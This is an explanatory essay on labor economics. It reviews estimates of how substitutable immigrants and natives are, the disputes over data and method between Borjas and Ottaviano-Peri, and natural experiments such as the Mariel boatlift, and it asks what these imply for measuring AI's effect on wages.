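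These numbers depend on the assumption that the relative demand for younger and older workers with the same education never changes. When Ottaviano and Peri added fixed effects for each experience group in each year, their coefficient shrank from −0.14 to −0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They attribute this to the large number of fixed effects, which leave little variation for estimating the coefficient. Changes in demand may also have produced part of the original estimate, and the census data can't separate the two explanations.

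For the education layer, the researcher first uses σₓ and the estimated weights to add up the effective hours of each education group, and then runs

log wᵢₜ = dₜ + aᵢ + bᵢ × year − (1/σₑ) × log Lᵢₜ

The year effects dₜ again remove whatever affects all workers. The regression can no longer include a separate effect for every education group in every year, because there would be as many effects as observations. Instead, it includes a constant aᵢ and a trend bᵢ for each group, as in Katz and Murphy's regression, so any sudden change in demand stays in the data. Borjas had 20 observations and estimated 1/σₑ at 0.741, with a standard error of 0.646. That puts σₑ at about 1.3, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out perfect substitutes. Forty years of data were barely enough for this layer, so a few years of national wages would probably not be enough to estimate an elasticity for AI.

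Ottaviano and Peri replaced the single σₑ with three elasticities and used 44 years of annual CPS data. They settled on an elasticity of about 2 between workers with at most a high school diploma and those with at least some college. They found 25 or more between people with and without a diploma, and about 10 between people with some college and those with a degree. They firmly rejected Borjas's assumption that the three are equal.

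Neither paper estimates the elasticity between capital and labor. Borjas had only five observations, one per census, so he took an elasticity of 1 from earlier research.

### From elasticities to wage effects

The last step is to feed actual immigration through the model. Let m be the percentage growth of all effective labor due to immigration, mᵢ the growth of an education group and mᵢⱼ the growth of a cell. If natives keep working the same hours, the wage of a native in that cell changes by

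average change + (m − mᵢ)/σₑ + (mᵢ − mᵢⱼ)/σₓ + mᵢⱼ/σₘ

Workers' wages rise when their group grows more slowly than the larger group around it, and they rise more when the groups are poor substitutes. The average wage change depends on how capital adjusts. With Borjas's elasticities and capital fixed, a 10% increase in the number of college graduates with 16 to 20 years of experience lowers their wages by 3.5% and those of other graduates by 0.6%, and raises the wages of everyone without a degree by 0.3%.

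Ottaviano and Peri warn against treating immigration's partial effect on wages as its total effect. Their estimates imply a partial effect of about −1% on native wages when immigration enlarges a cell by 10%. Immigrants added 11.4% to hours worked between 1990 and 2006, so the partial effect alone would imply that natives lost 1.1%. The total effect also includes the gains natives get from inflows into other cells, and the effect of the new capital that follows.

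### An example with two skill groups

Take an economy with two groups, workers with and without a college degree. In the first decade, the hours of graduates grow by 10% relative to everyone else's, and their relative wage rises by 1%. In the second decade, their relative hours grow by 30% and their relative wage falls by 9%. If demand for graduates raises their relative wage by the same b percent in each decade, then

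1 = b − 10/σ

−9 = b − 30/σ

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 10 = 20/σ, so σ is 2 and b is 6. Growing demand would have raised the relative pay of graduates by 6% a decade, but in the first decade the growth in their numbers reduced that increase by 5 percentage points.

Immigration now adds 10% to the hours of workers without a degree and 2% to those of graduates. Each group earns half of all wages, so effective labor grows by 6%. Workers without a degree lose (6 − 10)/2, or 2%, relative to the average wage, and graduates gain 2%.

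The next layer splits each group into immigrants and natives, with an elasticity of 20 between them. Suppose immigrants initially earned 20% of the pay in the group without degrees and 10% among graduates. For the groups to grow by 10% and 2%, the number of immigrants must rise by 50% among those without degrees and 20% among graduates. Natives without a degree then get back 10/20, or 0.5%, and native graduates gain 0.1%. Existing immigrants' wages change by a further (10 − 50)/20, or −2%, if they have no degree, and by −0.9% if they do.

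Finally, everyone loses another 1.8% if the capital stock stays the same and capital's share of income is 0.3, but nothing more if capital adjusts fully. The averages in the table weight each group by its earnings.

| Capital | Immigrants and natives | Natives without a degree | Natives with a degree | All natives | Earlier immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Perfect substitutes | −3.8% | +0.2% | −1.7% | −2.5% |
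| Fixed | Elasticity of 20 | −3.3% | +0.3% | −1.4% | −4.1% |
| Adjusted | Perfect substitutes | −2.0% | +2.0% | +0.1% | −0.7% |
| Adjusted | Elasticity of 20 | −1.5% | +2.1% | +0.4% | −2.3% |

The wage data, the inflow and the elasticity between skill groups are the same in every row. But natives as a whole lose 1.7% under one pair of assumptions and gain 0.4% under another, and the assumption about capital accounts for most of the difference.

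### Why the published results conflict

Borjas simulated the immigration of 1980 to 2000, which increased the supply of working men by 11.0%. In the simulation, the average native's wage fell by 3.2%. Natives without a high school diploma lost 8.9%, high school graduates 2.6% and college graduates 4.9%, while people with some college lost almost nothing. Borjas held capital fixed for the whole period and described the results as short-run effects.

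Ottaviano and Peri (2012), in *Rethinking the effect of immigration on wages*, found that immigration from 1990 to 2006 raised the average native's wage by 0.6% in the long run and lowered earlier immigrants' wages by 6.7%. Natives without a diploma gained between 0.6% and 1.7%. The 2008 working paper gives the same average for natives and a gain of 0.3% for those without a diploma. It also applies both sets of assumptions to the same inflow, so the comparison isn't affected by a difference in periods. The older elasticities in the table come from Borjas and Katz (2007), who kept Borjas's four equal education groups but put the elasticity between them at 2.4.

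| Elasticities | Natives | Capital fixed | Capital fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 between all education groups; immigrants and natives perfect substitutes | All | −3.0% | +0.1% |
| Same | Without a diploma | −7.8% | −4.7% |
| 20 between people with and without a diploma; 20 between immigrants and natives | All | −2.5% | +0.6% |
| Same | Without a diploma | −2.8% | +0.3% |

For natives as a whole, the capital assumption changes the result by 3.1 percentage points and the elasticities change it by only half a point. The average wage effect depends on the inverse labor demand elasticity, −αλ/(1 − α + λ), where α is capital's share and λ is infinite if the capital stock cannot respond and zero if it adjusts fully. With α at 0.3, an 11% larger workforce lowers the average wage by 3.3% in the first case, which is nearly the loss that Borjas reported, and by nothing in the second. The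 formula contains no elasticity between groups of workers, so Borjas could have changed all of those elasticities and still found an average loss of about 3%.

It is hard to defend assuming a fixed capital stock over 20 years, because immigrants arrive gradually and firms keep investing as they do. Ottaviano and Peri assume that investment closes a tenth of any gap in capital per worker each year, a rate they take from research on economic growth and check against US data. On this assumption, natives were 0.4% worse off in 2007, at the end of the inflow, and the loss would have disappeared by 2012 if immigration had stopped. This is a better guide to the short run than assuming either no adjustment or full adjustment, although it assumes that capital responds to immigration as it does to other shocks.

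The same choice about capital will be more awkward for AI. Chips and data centers are capital, so a simulation that held all capital fixed would leave no room for AI to grow. A simulation would need one assumption about how fast the equipment that AI runs on can expand, and another for the offices, vehicles and machines that people use.

For natives without a diploma, the estimated wage loss depends more on the elasticities than on capital. Immigration raised the hours of people without a diploma by 23.6% and those of high school graduates by 10.0%. If the two groups are poor substitutes, the effect of the larger inflow falls mainly on the few natives who left school early. If they are close substitutes, the effect is spread over everyone with a high school diploma or less, whose hours grew by 13.2%, not far from the 10.0% among more educated workers. With capital adjusted and immigrants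 still perfect substitutes for natives, treating the two groups as close substitutes by itself reduces the loss for natives without a diploma from 4.7% to about 0.5%. I think the newer grouping has better evidence, since it rests on 44 annual observations, while Borjas's single elasticity rests on 20.

Once capital has fully adjusted, the average wage of all workers is unchanged, so natives as a whole can gain only if earlier immigrants lose. If natives and immigrants are perfect substitutes, their wages change equally within each cell and the average gain for natives almost disappears. The reported 0.6% gain therefore depends on an inverse elasticity of about 0.05. Manacorda, Manning and Wadsworth, who used a similar model for Britain, also found a small but statistically significant inverse elasticity, according to Ottaviano and Peri. Borjas, Grogger and Hanson, working with almost the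 same US data, could not distinguish it from zero in most of their regressions.

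## The dispute over whether immigrants and natives are perfect substitutes

An early version of Ottaviano and Peri's study, from 2007, put the elasticity of substitution between immigrants and natives with the same education and experience at about 6.6. In a simulation using that value, immigration from 1990 to 2004 raised native wages by 1.8% in the long run and cut the wages of earlier immigrants by 19.8%. When the simulation assumed perfect substitution instead, native wages rose by 0.1% and earlier immigrants' wages fell by 0.9%. The loss for natives without a high school diploma grew from 1.1% to 4.2%. The White House Council of Economic Advisers cited such findings when it defended President Bush's immigration proposals.

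Borjas, Grogger and Hanson (2008), in *Imperfect Substitution between Immigrants and Natives*, got the programs and data from Peri and concluded that the elasticity of substitution was infinite. Both teams regressed the relative wage of immigrants on their relative numbers across 32 skill cells, so they estimated the inverse of the elasticity. The inverse is about 0.15 when the elasticity is 6.6, 0.05 when it is 20, and zero when immigrants and natives are perfect substitutes. Decisions about whom to include in the sample can produce differences that small.

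### High-school students counted as dropouts

The census records the schooling that people have completed. A 17-year-old in the last year of high school has completed only eleven grades, and the 2007 version counted anyone like that as a high school dropout if they had worked for at least a week in the previous year. Borjas and colleagues show what this did to the cell of workers without a diploma and with less than five years of experience in 2000:

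| | Students included | Students removed |
|---|---|---|
| Natives | 4.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Immigrants | 576,000 | 398,000 |
| Immigrants per 100 natives | 13 | 31 |
| Average weekly pay, natives | $209 | $313 |
| Average weekly pay, immigrants | $329 | $359 |
| Immigrant pay relative to native pay | 157% | 115% |

Most of the students were natives with low-paid part-time jobs. Including them made immigrants in this cell look scarce and well paid, which is the pattern imperfect substitution would produce.

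For men's weekly earnings, the critics' replication gave an inverse elasticity of 0.067. The estimate fell to 0.026 when the critics removed 17- and 18-year-old high school students, which affects one cell in each census year, or 6 of the 192 observations. They treated this drop as enough to overturn the original result, but the new estimate has a standard error of 0.097, so the data are compatible with anything from a negative number to 0.2. When they removed all students, including those in college, the estimate rose back to 0.065.

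Ottaviano and Peri preferred annual earnings for men and women together. On that measure, excluding all students lowers the inverse elasticity from 0.173 to 0.071, which means the elasticity rises from about 6 to 14. The inverse elasticity is still statistically different from zero, so students explain much, but not all, of the strong complementarity in the 2007 version.

### Measuring pay and hours

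Annual earnings are a poor measure of the price of labor because they also depend on how much people work. Suppose an inflow lowers immigrants' hourly wage by 1% relative to natives, and immigrants respond by working 2% fewer hours. Their relative annual earnings fall by about 3%, so a regression on annual earnings roughly triples the estimated inverse elasticity. The error could go the other way, since nobody knows which group's hours respond more to pay.

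Many studies of wage inequality measure wages from full-time workers only but count everyone's hours as labor supply. Using this method, Borjas and colleagues found an inverse elasticity of −0.019 for men and 0.000 for men and women together, with standard errors of 0.028 and 0.023. These estimates are precise enough to make 0.05 unlikely, and they are the best evidence in the 2008 critique. A different method keeps part-timers but weights each person's pay by hours worked. It gave 0.033 for men and 0.061 for women, and only the estimate for women is distinguishable from zero.

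The critics gave less weight to the results for women. Many women leave work for some years to raise children, so age minus schooling overstates their experience. Far more women also had jobs in 2000 than in 1960, and a change in the mix of men and women in a cell can change average pay even if pay for any given worker stays the same. In one of the critics' regressions, holding that mix constant cut the inverse elasticity from 0.049 to 0.024.

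They also found that Ottaviano and Peri's software treated each cell as if it were thousands of identical observations. The correct standard errors are about 36% larger.

The largest inverse elasticity in the critics' preferred set of estimates was 0.049, which implies an elasticity of 20.4. The critics offered this as proof that there was no strong complementarity. Four months later, Ottaviano and Peri's revised paper reported nearly the same number. The revision addressed much of the criticism by starting the sample at age 18, replacing annual earnings with weekly pay, and weighting people by their hours, though it still included 18-year-olds in their last months of high school. The new abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Immigration and wages* (2008), describes the imperfect substitution as "small but significant". After that, the two teams argued about whether 0.05 was really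 different from zero.

### Weights, averages and fixed effects

In *Substitution Between Immigrants, Natives, and Skill Groups*, Borjas, Grogger and Hanson (2011) examined Ottaviano and Peri's revised estimates, starting with an elasticity of 18.8 for men. Ottaviano and Peri had meant to exclude the self-employed from the wage data, but a coding error kept them in. Correcting the error raised the elasticity to 21.7.

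The next objection is to how Ottaviano and Peri weighted the cells, which was by total employment. The dependent variable is a ratio of two average wages, so its precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. A cell with 10,000 natives and 100 immigrants in the sample has five times the employment of a cell with 1,000 of each, but its wage ratio should get only about a fifth of the weight, because an average over 100 immigrants is imprecise.

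The critics also changed how pay was averaged. Ottaviano and Peri took the logarithm of average pay, while the critics took the average of the logarithms, as most labor economists do. For two workers who earn $400 and $1,600 a week, ordinary average pay is $1,000, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to $800. If pay among immigrants becomes more unequal while its ordinary average stays the same, only the critics' measure falls.

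Finally, they added fixed effects. Immigrants without a diploma include people who never went to school, while natives without one usually left school in their teens. This hidden difference in skill changes as the mix of countries that immigrants come from changes, and year effects remove the part of it that is common to all cells.

In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above. Standard errors are in brackets.

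| Change | All men: inverse elasticity | All men: elasticity | Full-time men: inverse elasticity | Full-time men: elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed removed | 0.046 (0.008) | 22 | 0.056 (0.006) | 18 |
| Weights based on precision | 0.030 (0.009) | 33 | 0.042 (0.004) | 24 |
| Average of log wages | 0.008 (0.017) | 125 | 0.033 (0.005) | 30 |
| Year effects | −0.008 (0.021) | Infinite | 0.020 (0.007) | 50 |
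| Cell effects | −0.008 (0.013) | Infinite | 0.009 (0.009) | 111 |
| Education-by-year and experience-by-year effects | −0.009 (0.034) | Infinite | −0.030 (0.031) | Infinite |

(A negative inverse elasticity makes no sense in the CES formula, so the table treats it as zero.)

The critics' case is strong for all men, because the estimate with cell and year effects is precise enough to reject 0.05. Their case is weaker for full-time men, although full-time pay was one of the three wage measures in their own preferred estimates of 2008. They call an elasticity of 50 "effectively infinite", but the estimate behind it is nearly three standard errors from zero. The last row adds little, because with so many fixed effects the confidence interval for all men includes both zero and 0.05. Showing that the true value is close to zero would take a different statistical test, not just an estimate that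 can't be distinguished from zero.

There are good reasons for the weights and fixed effects, but the choice of average is more debatable. An employer's wage bill depends on ordinary average pay, but a few very high earners can distort that average in a small cell. With the critics' measures, US data up to 2006 suggest an elasticity of 30 or more.

### Trends in demand

A change in demand that favors immigrants over natives, or the reverse, can still bias the comparison within a cell. To allow for that, Borjas and colleagues gave each cell its own time trend and still found no effect distinguishable from zero for men.

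Trends matter far more for the elasticity between workers with and without a high school diploma, because with one observation per year the researcher has to assume how relative demand changed. The critics tried five assumptions on annual data from 1963 to 2005, and ran the same test for college and high-school workers on data up to 2008:

| Assumed path of relative demand | With and without a diploma | College and high school |
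|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 43.5 | 3.1 |
| Straight line that bends in 1992 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Quadratic curve | Wrong sign | 1.9 |
| Cubic curve | 21 | 1.9 |
| Straight line with the best-fitting bend | Wrong sign | 1.7 |

The estimated elasticity of substitution between workers with and without a college education stays between 1.6 and 3.1, but the estimate for workers with and without a high school diploma can take almost any value. Ottaviano and Peri's finding that the latter two groups are close substitutes depends on assuming a linear time trend, so the evidence for it is weaker than 44 years of data might suggest. Comparing places instead of years doesn't settle the question either, because the estimated elasticity is 7.4 for the country as a whole, 14.5 across states and 41.7 across metropolitan areas.

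Estimating an elasticity for AI from a national time series will raise the same problem, and it will be worse because new models can shift the relative demand for AI several times a year. No smooth trend will capture those shifts.

### Jobs below the immigrants' qualifications

An engineer who drives a taxi after emigrating appears in the census as a college graduate but competes with other drivers. Economists call this downgrading. According to Dustmann and Schönberg, recent immigrants to the United Kingdom are overrepresented in the bottom 60% of the native wage distribution, although their education and experience would predict few of them there. Researchers have also found downgrading in Germany and the United States.

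Dustmann and Preston (2011), in *Estimating the Effect of Immigration on Wages*, showed that downgrading can make perfect substitutes look imperfect. In a made-up example, graduate jobs pay $30 an hour and other jobs pay $15, and within each kind of job employers don't care where a worker was born. Of 100 immigrant graduates, 20 work in the lower-paid jobs, so immigrant graduates earn $27 on average. All native graduates have graduate jobs and earn $30.

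Now another 100 immigrant graduates arrive. They are new to the country, and 32 of them start in the lower-paid jobs. The average wage for all 200 immigrants falls to $26.10, while natives still earn $30. The ratio of immigrants to natives has doubled and immigrants' relative wage has dropped by 3.3%, so a researcher who sorts workers by education will calculate an inverse elasticity of 0.05 and report an elasticity of 20, even though the true value is infinite.

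Fixed effects do not solve this, because the pay gap grows with the share of recent arrivals. A modest difference between newcomers and earlier immigrants, 32% against 20%, is enough to produce all of Ottaviano and Peri's estimate. Nobody has measured how much of the estimate comes from downgrading, so this doesn't prove that it is an artifact. Grouping workers by occupation instead of education reduces the problem, though people can change occupations in response to immigration.

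The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a company buys an agent marketed as a software engineer but uses it only to write routine tests, the agent competes with junior testers. In a dataset that classifies it as a software engineer, it would appear as a cheap worker whose arrival barely affects engineers' pay.

### Small samples and selective publication

Downgrading makes the inverse elasticity look too large. Sampling error in the number of workers makes it look too small. If a census sample contains 100 immigrants in some cell, chance alone makes the estimated size of that group wrong by about 10%. Wages do not respond to errors in a survey, so these errors dilute the relationship between wages and numbers. In the simplest case

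estimated effect = true effect × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the genuine differences in relative supply and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a true inverse elasticity of 0.05 shows up as 0.025, and an elasticity of 20 looks like 40.

Fixed effects make the dilution worse because they remove most of the real differences between cells but leave the errors. Aydemir and Borjas, in *Attenuation Bias in Measuring the Wage Impact of Immigration* (2011), found this problem in US and Canadian census data, and correcting for it substantially increased the estimated effect of immigration on wages. Dilution may also explain some of the drop toward zero in the lower rows of the table for men, which would favor Ottaviano and Peri in their dispute with Borjas.

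Published estimates can also mislead because researchers and journals tend to prefer results that are statistically significant and have the expected sign. In *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, the meta-analysis of college-educated and other workers that Barnett used, Havranek and co-authors compared this selective publication with sampling error. Sampling error pushes the inverse elasticities toward zero, and selective publication pushes them away from it. They found that selective publication has the larger effect, so their corrected elasticity is higher than most published ones. They did not study immigrants and natives, and one journal printed both sides of that dispute in the same issue. Still, a researcher who finds an inverse elasticity of 0.01 for AI and labor will probably have more trouble publishing it than one who finds 0.3.

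### A new instrument and newer data

All the estimates in the table come from ordinary regressions. If a boom in some line of work attracts immigrants and also raises their pay relative to natives, such a regression will underestimate the inverse elasticity. Caiumi and Peri (2025), in *Immigration's Effect on US Wages and Employment Redux*, address this with a shift-share instrument, which predicts the number of immigrants in each skill cell from older patterns and new totals. They build it in four steps:

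1. Take the immigrants who came from each of 12 origins, five countries and seven broader regions, between 1960 and 1980, and calculate what share of them fell into each of the 32 cells.
2. Multiply these shares by the total net immigration from the same origin in each later period.
3. Add up the results over all origins and add the immigrants who were in the cell to begin with.
4. Predict the number of natives by aging earlier cohorts, so that graduates with 15 years of experience in 1990 become graduates with 25 years in 2000.

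The instrument is the ratio of predicted immigrants to predicted natives. Mexican immigrants have tended to be young with little schooling, while Indian immigrants have tended to be older with degrees. Mexican immigration declined after 2000 and Indian immigration grew, so the instrument predicts fewer immigrants in young, less educated cells and more in middle-aged, highly educated ones. Unusual demand for particular skills in the United States after 1980 does not affect the instrument unless it also changed how many people came from each country.

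Using an instrument, Caiumi and Peri estimate an inverse elasticity of 0.058 to 0.065 for men and women together from 2000 to 2023. They summarize their preferred results as an elasticity of 16 to 20. Ordinary regressions with cell and year effects give an inverse elasticity of 0.051 to 0.060 for the same years. These estimates could be slightly lower because sampling error may pull them toward zero, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

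The results for 1980 to 2019 are less favorable to their case. With the same instrument, the inverse elasticity is between −0.009 and 0.009 for men, which is not statistically significant, and 0.018 to 0.030 for men and women together. So for men, in a period that overlaps with the one Borjas and colleagues studied, Peri's improved method produces a result that agrees with the critics'. Caiumi and Peri attribute the difference to the changing mix of immigrants, since recent immigrants are more likely to have degrees and less likely to have little schooling than those who came before 2000.

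Their estimates by education support this explanation in part. The inverse elasticity is 0.10 to 0.12 for college graduates (an elasticity of about 10) and below 0.02 for people with only a high school diploma (an elasticity of at least 50). However, these regressions leave out year effects, the control that much reduced the estimate in the earlier dispute. The inverse elasticity for people without a diploma also falls from about 0.1 to between 0.03 and 0.04 when the sample includes only full-time workers.

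Two of the old objections remain open. Caiumi and Peri still use the logarithm of average pay, and they still weight cells by employment, although their unweighted results are similar. They also leave out each of the five largest origins in turn to check whether one country drives the result. India is not among the five, although they give Indian engineers hired by technology firms as their example of immigration that demand might have caused. A separate check that treats India as its own origin changes the results little.

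They also calculate that immigration from 2000 to 2023 raised the wages of natives with at most a high school diploma by 2.6% to 3.4%. Most of that gain comes from the inflow of graduates, who complement less educated workers, and would exist even if immigrants and natives were perfect substitutes. The estimated gain for the average native is 0.6% to 0.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in most versions of the calculation.

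### Moving toward communication tasks

Peri and Sparber (2009), in *Task Specialization, Comparative Advantages, and the Effects of Immigration on Wages*, explain that employers may treat immigrants and natives with the same schooling and experience differently because they do different tasks. Natives usually speak the language better, so immigrants specialize in manual work and natives shift toward jobs that involve more communication. For example, an immigrant plumber may take over repairs while a native plumber moves into certification or office work. The two then complement each other, even though they look identical in the census.

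Caiumi and Peri test this with O*NET's ratings of the abilities each occupation requires. Their manual index averages the ratings for 19 abilities, such as finger dexterity and stamina. Their communication index averages the ratings for oral comprehension, oral expression, written comprehension and written expression. Between 2000 and 2023, a 1% rise in immigrants relative to natives in a cell raised the ratio of communication to manual tasks among natives by 0.12% to 0.21%.

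They also find that natives moved into better-paid occupations, but this result is less reliable. For 1980 to 2019, the estimate is positive for men and women together, close to zero for men in the full sample, and negative for women. A change in the mix of men and women probably accounts for much of the combined estimate.

A further problem with task shares is that they can change even when nobody switches tasks. Suppose 60 natives do manual work and 40 do communication work. After an inflow of immigrants, the numbers fall to 40 and 36. The share in communication jobs has risen from 40% to 47%, although nobody has moved into one and four people have left. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see whether anyone switched. Dustmann and Schönberg report mixed results from studies that did this. A study of an inflow from the Czech Republic into German border regions found a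 higher share of natives in nonroutine jobs but no sign that individual workers had switched into them. Two others did find that natives moved to different tasks.

If the explanation is right, the elasticity of substitution between two groups depends on how easily people can change what they do, and it may take years to reach its long-run value. A bookkeeper whose employer starts using AI may switch to advising clients, and would then look like a complement to AI. A measurement in the first months would miss that switch, and AI might learn to advise clients before the elasticity reaches its long-run value.

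### The difference a thousandfold increase makes

For immigration, the gap between 20 and infinity has modest consequences. With 10% more immigrants relative to natives, it changes their relative wage by half a percent. The number of AI systems can grow much faster than that. To see the effect, take the formula that combines immigrants and natives in a cell, put AI in the immigrants' place, set both weights to one and leave out capital:

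Y = [H^((σ−1)/σ) + A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

H is the number of workers, A is the amount of AI, and Y is output. The wage is (Y/H)^(1/σ). With one unit of AI per worker, labor receives half of all income at any elasticity. The table shows the effect of increasing AI to 1,000 units per worker.

| Elasticity | Wage with 1 unit of AI per worker | Wage with 1,000 units | Change in the wage | Labor's share of income with 1,000 units |
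|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 1.13 | 2.85 | +152% | 0.28% |
| 10 | 1.08 | 2.00 | +85% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 1.04 | 1.41 | +36% | 0.14% |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10% |

The wage rises by more than a third if the elasticity is 20, but does not rise if it is infinite. In both cases, labor's share of income falls from 50% to about 0.1%. Output per worker grows almost 500-fold, so workers receive only a tiny part of the increase even when their wage rises.

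When AI is abundant, the wage in this formula is close to the amount of AI per worker raised to the power 1/σ. If σ is 20, each tenfold increase in AI then raises the wage by about 12%. The effect of a small error in the inverse elasticity, 1/σ, also grows with the amount of AI. Caiumi and Peri's estimate of 0.065 has a standard error of 0.021, which is precise by the standards of this literature. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.11, which at 1,000 units of AI per worker gives wages from about 1.2 to 2.1. To be equally useful, an elasticity for AI would have to be much more precise than the one for immigrants. It would also have to hold over a far wider range than any immigration study has covered.

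Leaving out capital matters even more. Suppose buildings, vehicles and other equipment receive 30% of income, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, and their quantity stays fixed while AI grows from 1 to 1,000 units per worker. The wage then falls by 79% if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor is 20, and by 85% if it is infinite.

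## Using sudden arrivals of workers to find cause and effect

Immigrants tend to go where jobs and pay are growing, so a simple comparison of cities can hide a fall in wages caused by immigration. Comparing two groups of workers within the same city removes the effect of a boom that lifts everyone's pay, but not the effect of a construction boom that attracts immigrant builders.

Researchers therefore look for immigrants who came for reasons unrelated to local wages. They have used political crises, the settlement patterns of earlier immigrants, and lotteries for work visas.

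### The Mariel boatlift

On April 20, 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to move to the United States could leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 people crossed to Florida on private boats over the next few months, and at least half of them settled in Miami. They left because of a decision in Havana and chose Miami mostly because other Cubans lived there, so the state of Miami's labor market had little to do with their arrival. *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (Card, 1989) estimated that the new arrivals increased the city's labor force by 7%.

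Unemployment in Miami rose from 5.0% in April 1980 to 7.1% in July, but unemployment in Florida and in the country as a whole followed a similar path. Card therefore compared Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa-St. Petersburg, which had many Black and Hispanic workers and similar economic growth. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other cities from the change in Miami. The result is the effect of the boatlift if Miami would have followed the same path as the other cities without it.

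Using CPS data for 1979 to 1985, Card found almost no effect on non-Cuban workers. White workers' wages, adjusted for inflation, stayed roughly constant in Miami and the comparison cities. Black workers' wages held steady in Miami until 1981 while they fell in the comparison cities. They dropped in Miami in 1982 and 1983, which Card attributed to the recession, and then recovered. Card also sorted Miami's non-Cuban workers into four groups by predicted pay, based on their schooling, experience, sex and race. The gap between the top and bottom groups did not widen.

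Cubans' average pay in Miami fell by about 9% from 1979 to 1985, but much of the drop came from adding the Mariel immigrants to the group. They earned 34% less than other Cubans, so their arrival would have lowered the average even if nobody else's pay had changed. Cuban wages in Miami did not fall relative to Cuban wages in the rest of the country, where newcomers made up a similar share.

Cuban unemployment was about 3 percentage points higher in 1980 and 1981 than earlier and later patterns would suggest. Card showed that this is about the increase one would expect if a fifth of the newcomers themselves had no job. His finding makes it hard to defend the conclusion of Michaillat (2026), in *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment*, that every 100 arrivals pushed 15 local Cubans into unemployment. Michaillat gets that figure by dividing the 3-point increase by the 20% growth of the Cuban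 labor force.

Miami may have absorbed the newcomers partly because fewer other people moved there. Its population grew by 2.5% a year in the 1970s but only 1.4% a year after April 1980, a sharper slowdown than in the rest of Florida. The city also had many clothing factories and service businesses that were used to hiring immigrants. Firms may also have changed how they worked. According to *How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* (2004), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, fewer people used computers at work in Miami after the boatlift than in cities that had similar levels of computer-based employment before it. Card warned that Miami was an unusual city, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

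### The wages of Miami's high school dropouts

About 60% of the Mariel immigrants had not finished high school, compared with 27% of Miami's workforce. Their arrival increased the number of workers without a diploma by 18% and each of the other education groups by only 3% to 5%. In *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017), Borjas therefore looked at non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 who had no diploma. Before the boatlift, these men earned about 10% less per week in Miami than in the rest of the country. By 1985 they earned about a third less, and by 1990 their wages had recovered.

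Borjas also objected to Card's comparison cities, which Card had chosen partly because their employment growth up to 1984 resembled Miami's. If the boatlift slowed growth in Miami, this rule selects cities that were doing badly for some other reason, and the comparison understates the harm. Borjas instead picked cities where employment had grown about as fast as Miami's before 1980. Relative to them, the pay of Miami's dropouts fell by 35% between 1979 and 1985. It still fell by 22% relative to Card's cities, so the choice of cities explains only part of the disagreement, and most of it comes from whose wages the two economists measured.

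Peri and Yasenov (2015), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, chose the comparison with a method called synthetic control:

1. Pick some measures of the labor market, such as wage and employment growth before 1980.
2. Find the weighted mix of other cities that comes closest to Miami on those measures. In one of Borjas's versions, the mix was 40% Anaheim, 20% Rochester and 18% San Diego, with smaller weights elsewhere.
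3. Treat the later path of the mix as an estimate of what would have happened in Miami without the boatlift.

Peri and Yasenov found no significant difference in the wages of non-Cuban dropouts. Borjas used the same method and found a large drop, so the method doesn't explain the conflict either. Peri and Yasenov's sample included women, non-Cuban Hispanics and people aged 16 to 18. Borjas (2016) replied that nearly all of these teenagers were still in high school and so weren't dropouts. Critics had found the same mistake in Ottaviano and Peri's first estimates. At least a third of the non-Cuban Hispanics were themselves immigrants who had arrived in the 1980s.

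Peri and Yasenov attribute Borjas's result to small samples and measurement error. Borjas's main survey covered an average of fewer than 20 male dropouts in Miami each year. If the standard deviation of their log weekly pay was 0.6, chance could move a single year's average by about 25% in either direction. But Borjas averaged over three years, which narrows the range to about 15%. A second survey with roughly twice as many men also showed a fall in pay.

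Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt (2019) found a more serious problem. In 1980, the share of Black men among the Miami dropouts in the survey rose suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the boatlift, and Black men earned less. Suppose 10 of 20 men in the sample are Black and earn $200 a week, while the other 10 earn $300, for an average of $250. If 16 of the next 20 are Black, the average drops 12%, to $220, even though neither group's pay has changed. Better comparison cities can't fix this, because the error is in the data for Miami. Borjas replied that wages still fell after an adjustment for race, but the adjustment relies on the same few men.

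The Mariel evidence is fairly reliable for the average worker in Miami, whose pay did not visibly fall when the workforce grew by 7%. There are too few data on dropouts to distinguish a large loss in pay from no loss.

Later researchers have looked for episodes with better records. In *The Economic Impact of Migrants from Hurricane Maria* (2020), Peri, Rury and Wiltshire studied people who fled from Puerto Rico to Orlando, using the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages instead of a small survey. They found no job losses among existing workers and small wage effects, positive in some industries and negative in others. Even well-recorded natural experiments have limits, however. Caiumi and Peri point out that most immigration to the United States is slower, more predictable and more spread out than a boatlift or a flight from a hurricane, and employers have more time to prepare for it.

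### The end of the Bracero program

A natural experiment can also take workers away. Under the Bracero program, Mexican workers came to work on US farms. The US government ended the program in the 1960s and excluded nearly half a million of them. If farm technology had stayed the same, the pay of the remaining farm workers should have risen. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) found that their pay did not rise, and they argue that growers switched to machines instead. According to Dustmann and Schönberg, San (2023) found that agricultural firms also focused more of their innovation on saving labor after the program ended.

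Other cases fit this pattern. Southern farms used more capital after Black workers left following the Mississippi flood of 1927, and US factories in areas with more immigration adopted less machinery per unit of output.

Dustmann and Schönberg show how much such adjustments matter with a task model in which capital's share of income, α, equals the share of tasks that machines do. An inflow makes labor cheaper, so firms return some tasks to people. If natives' employment does not change, the average wage effect becomes

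(effect with fixed technology) × [1 + (change in α per unit of inflow) / (α(1 − α))]

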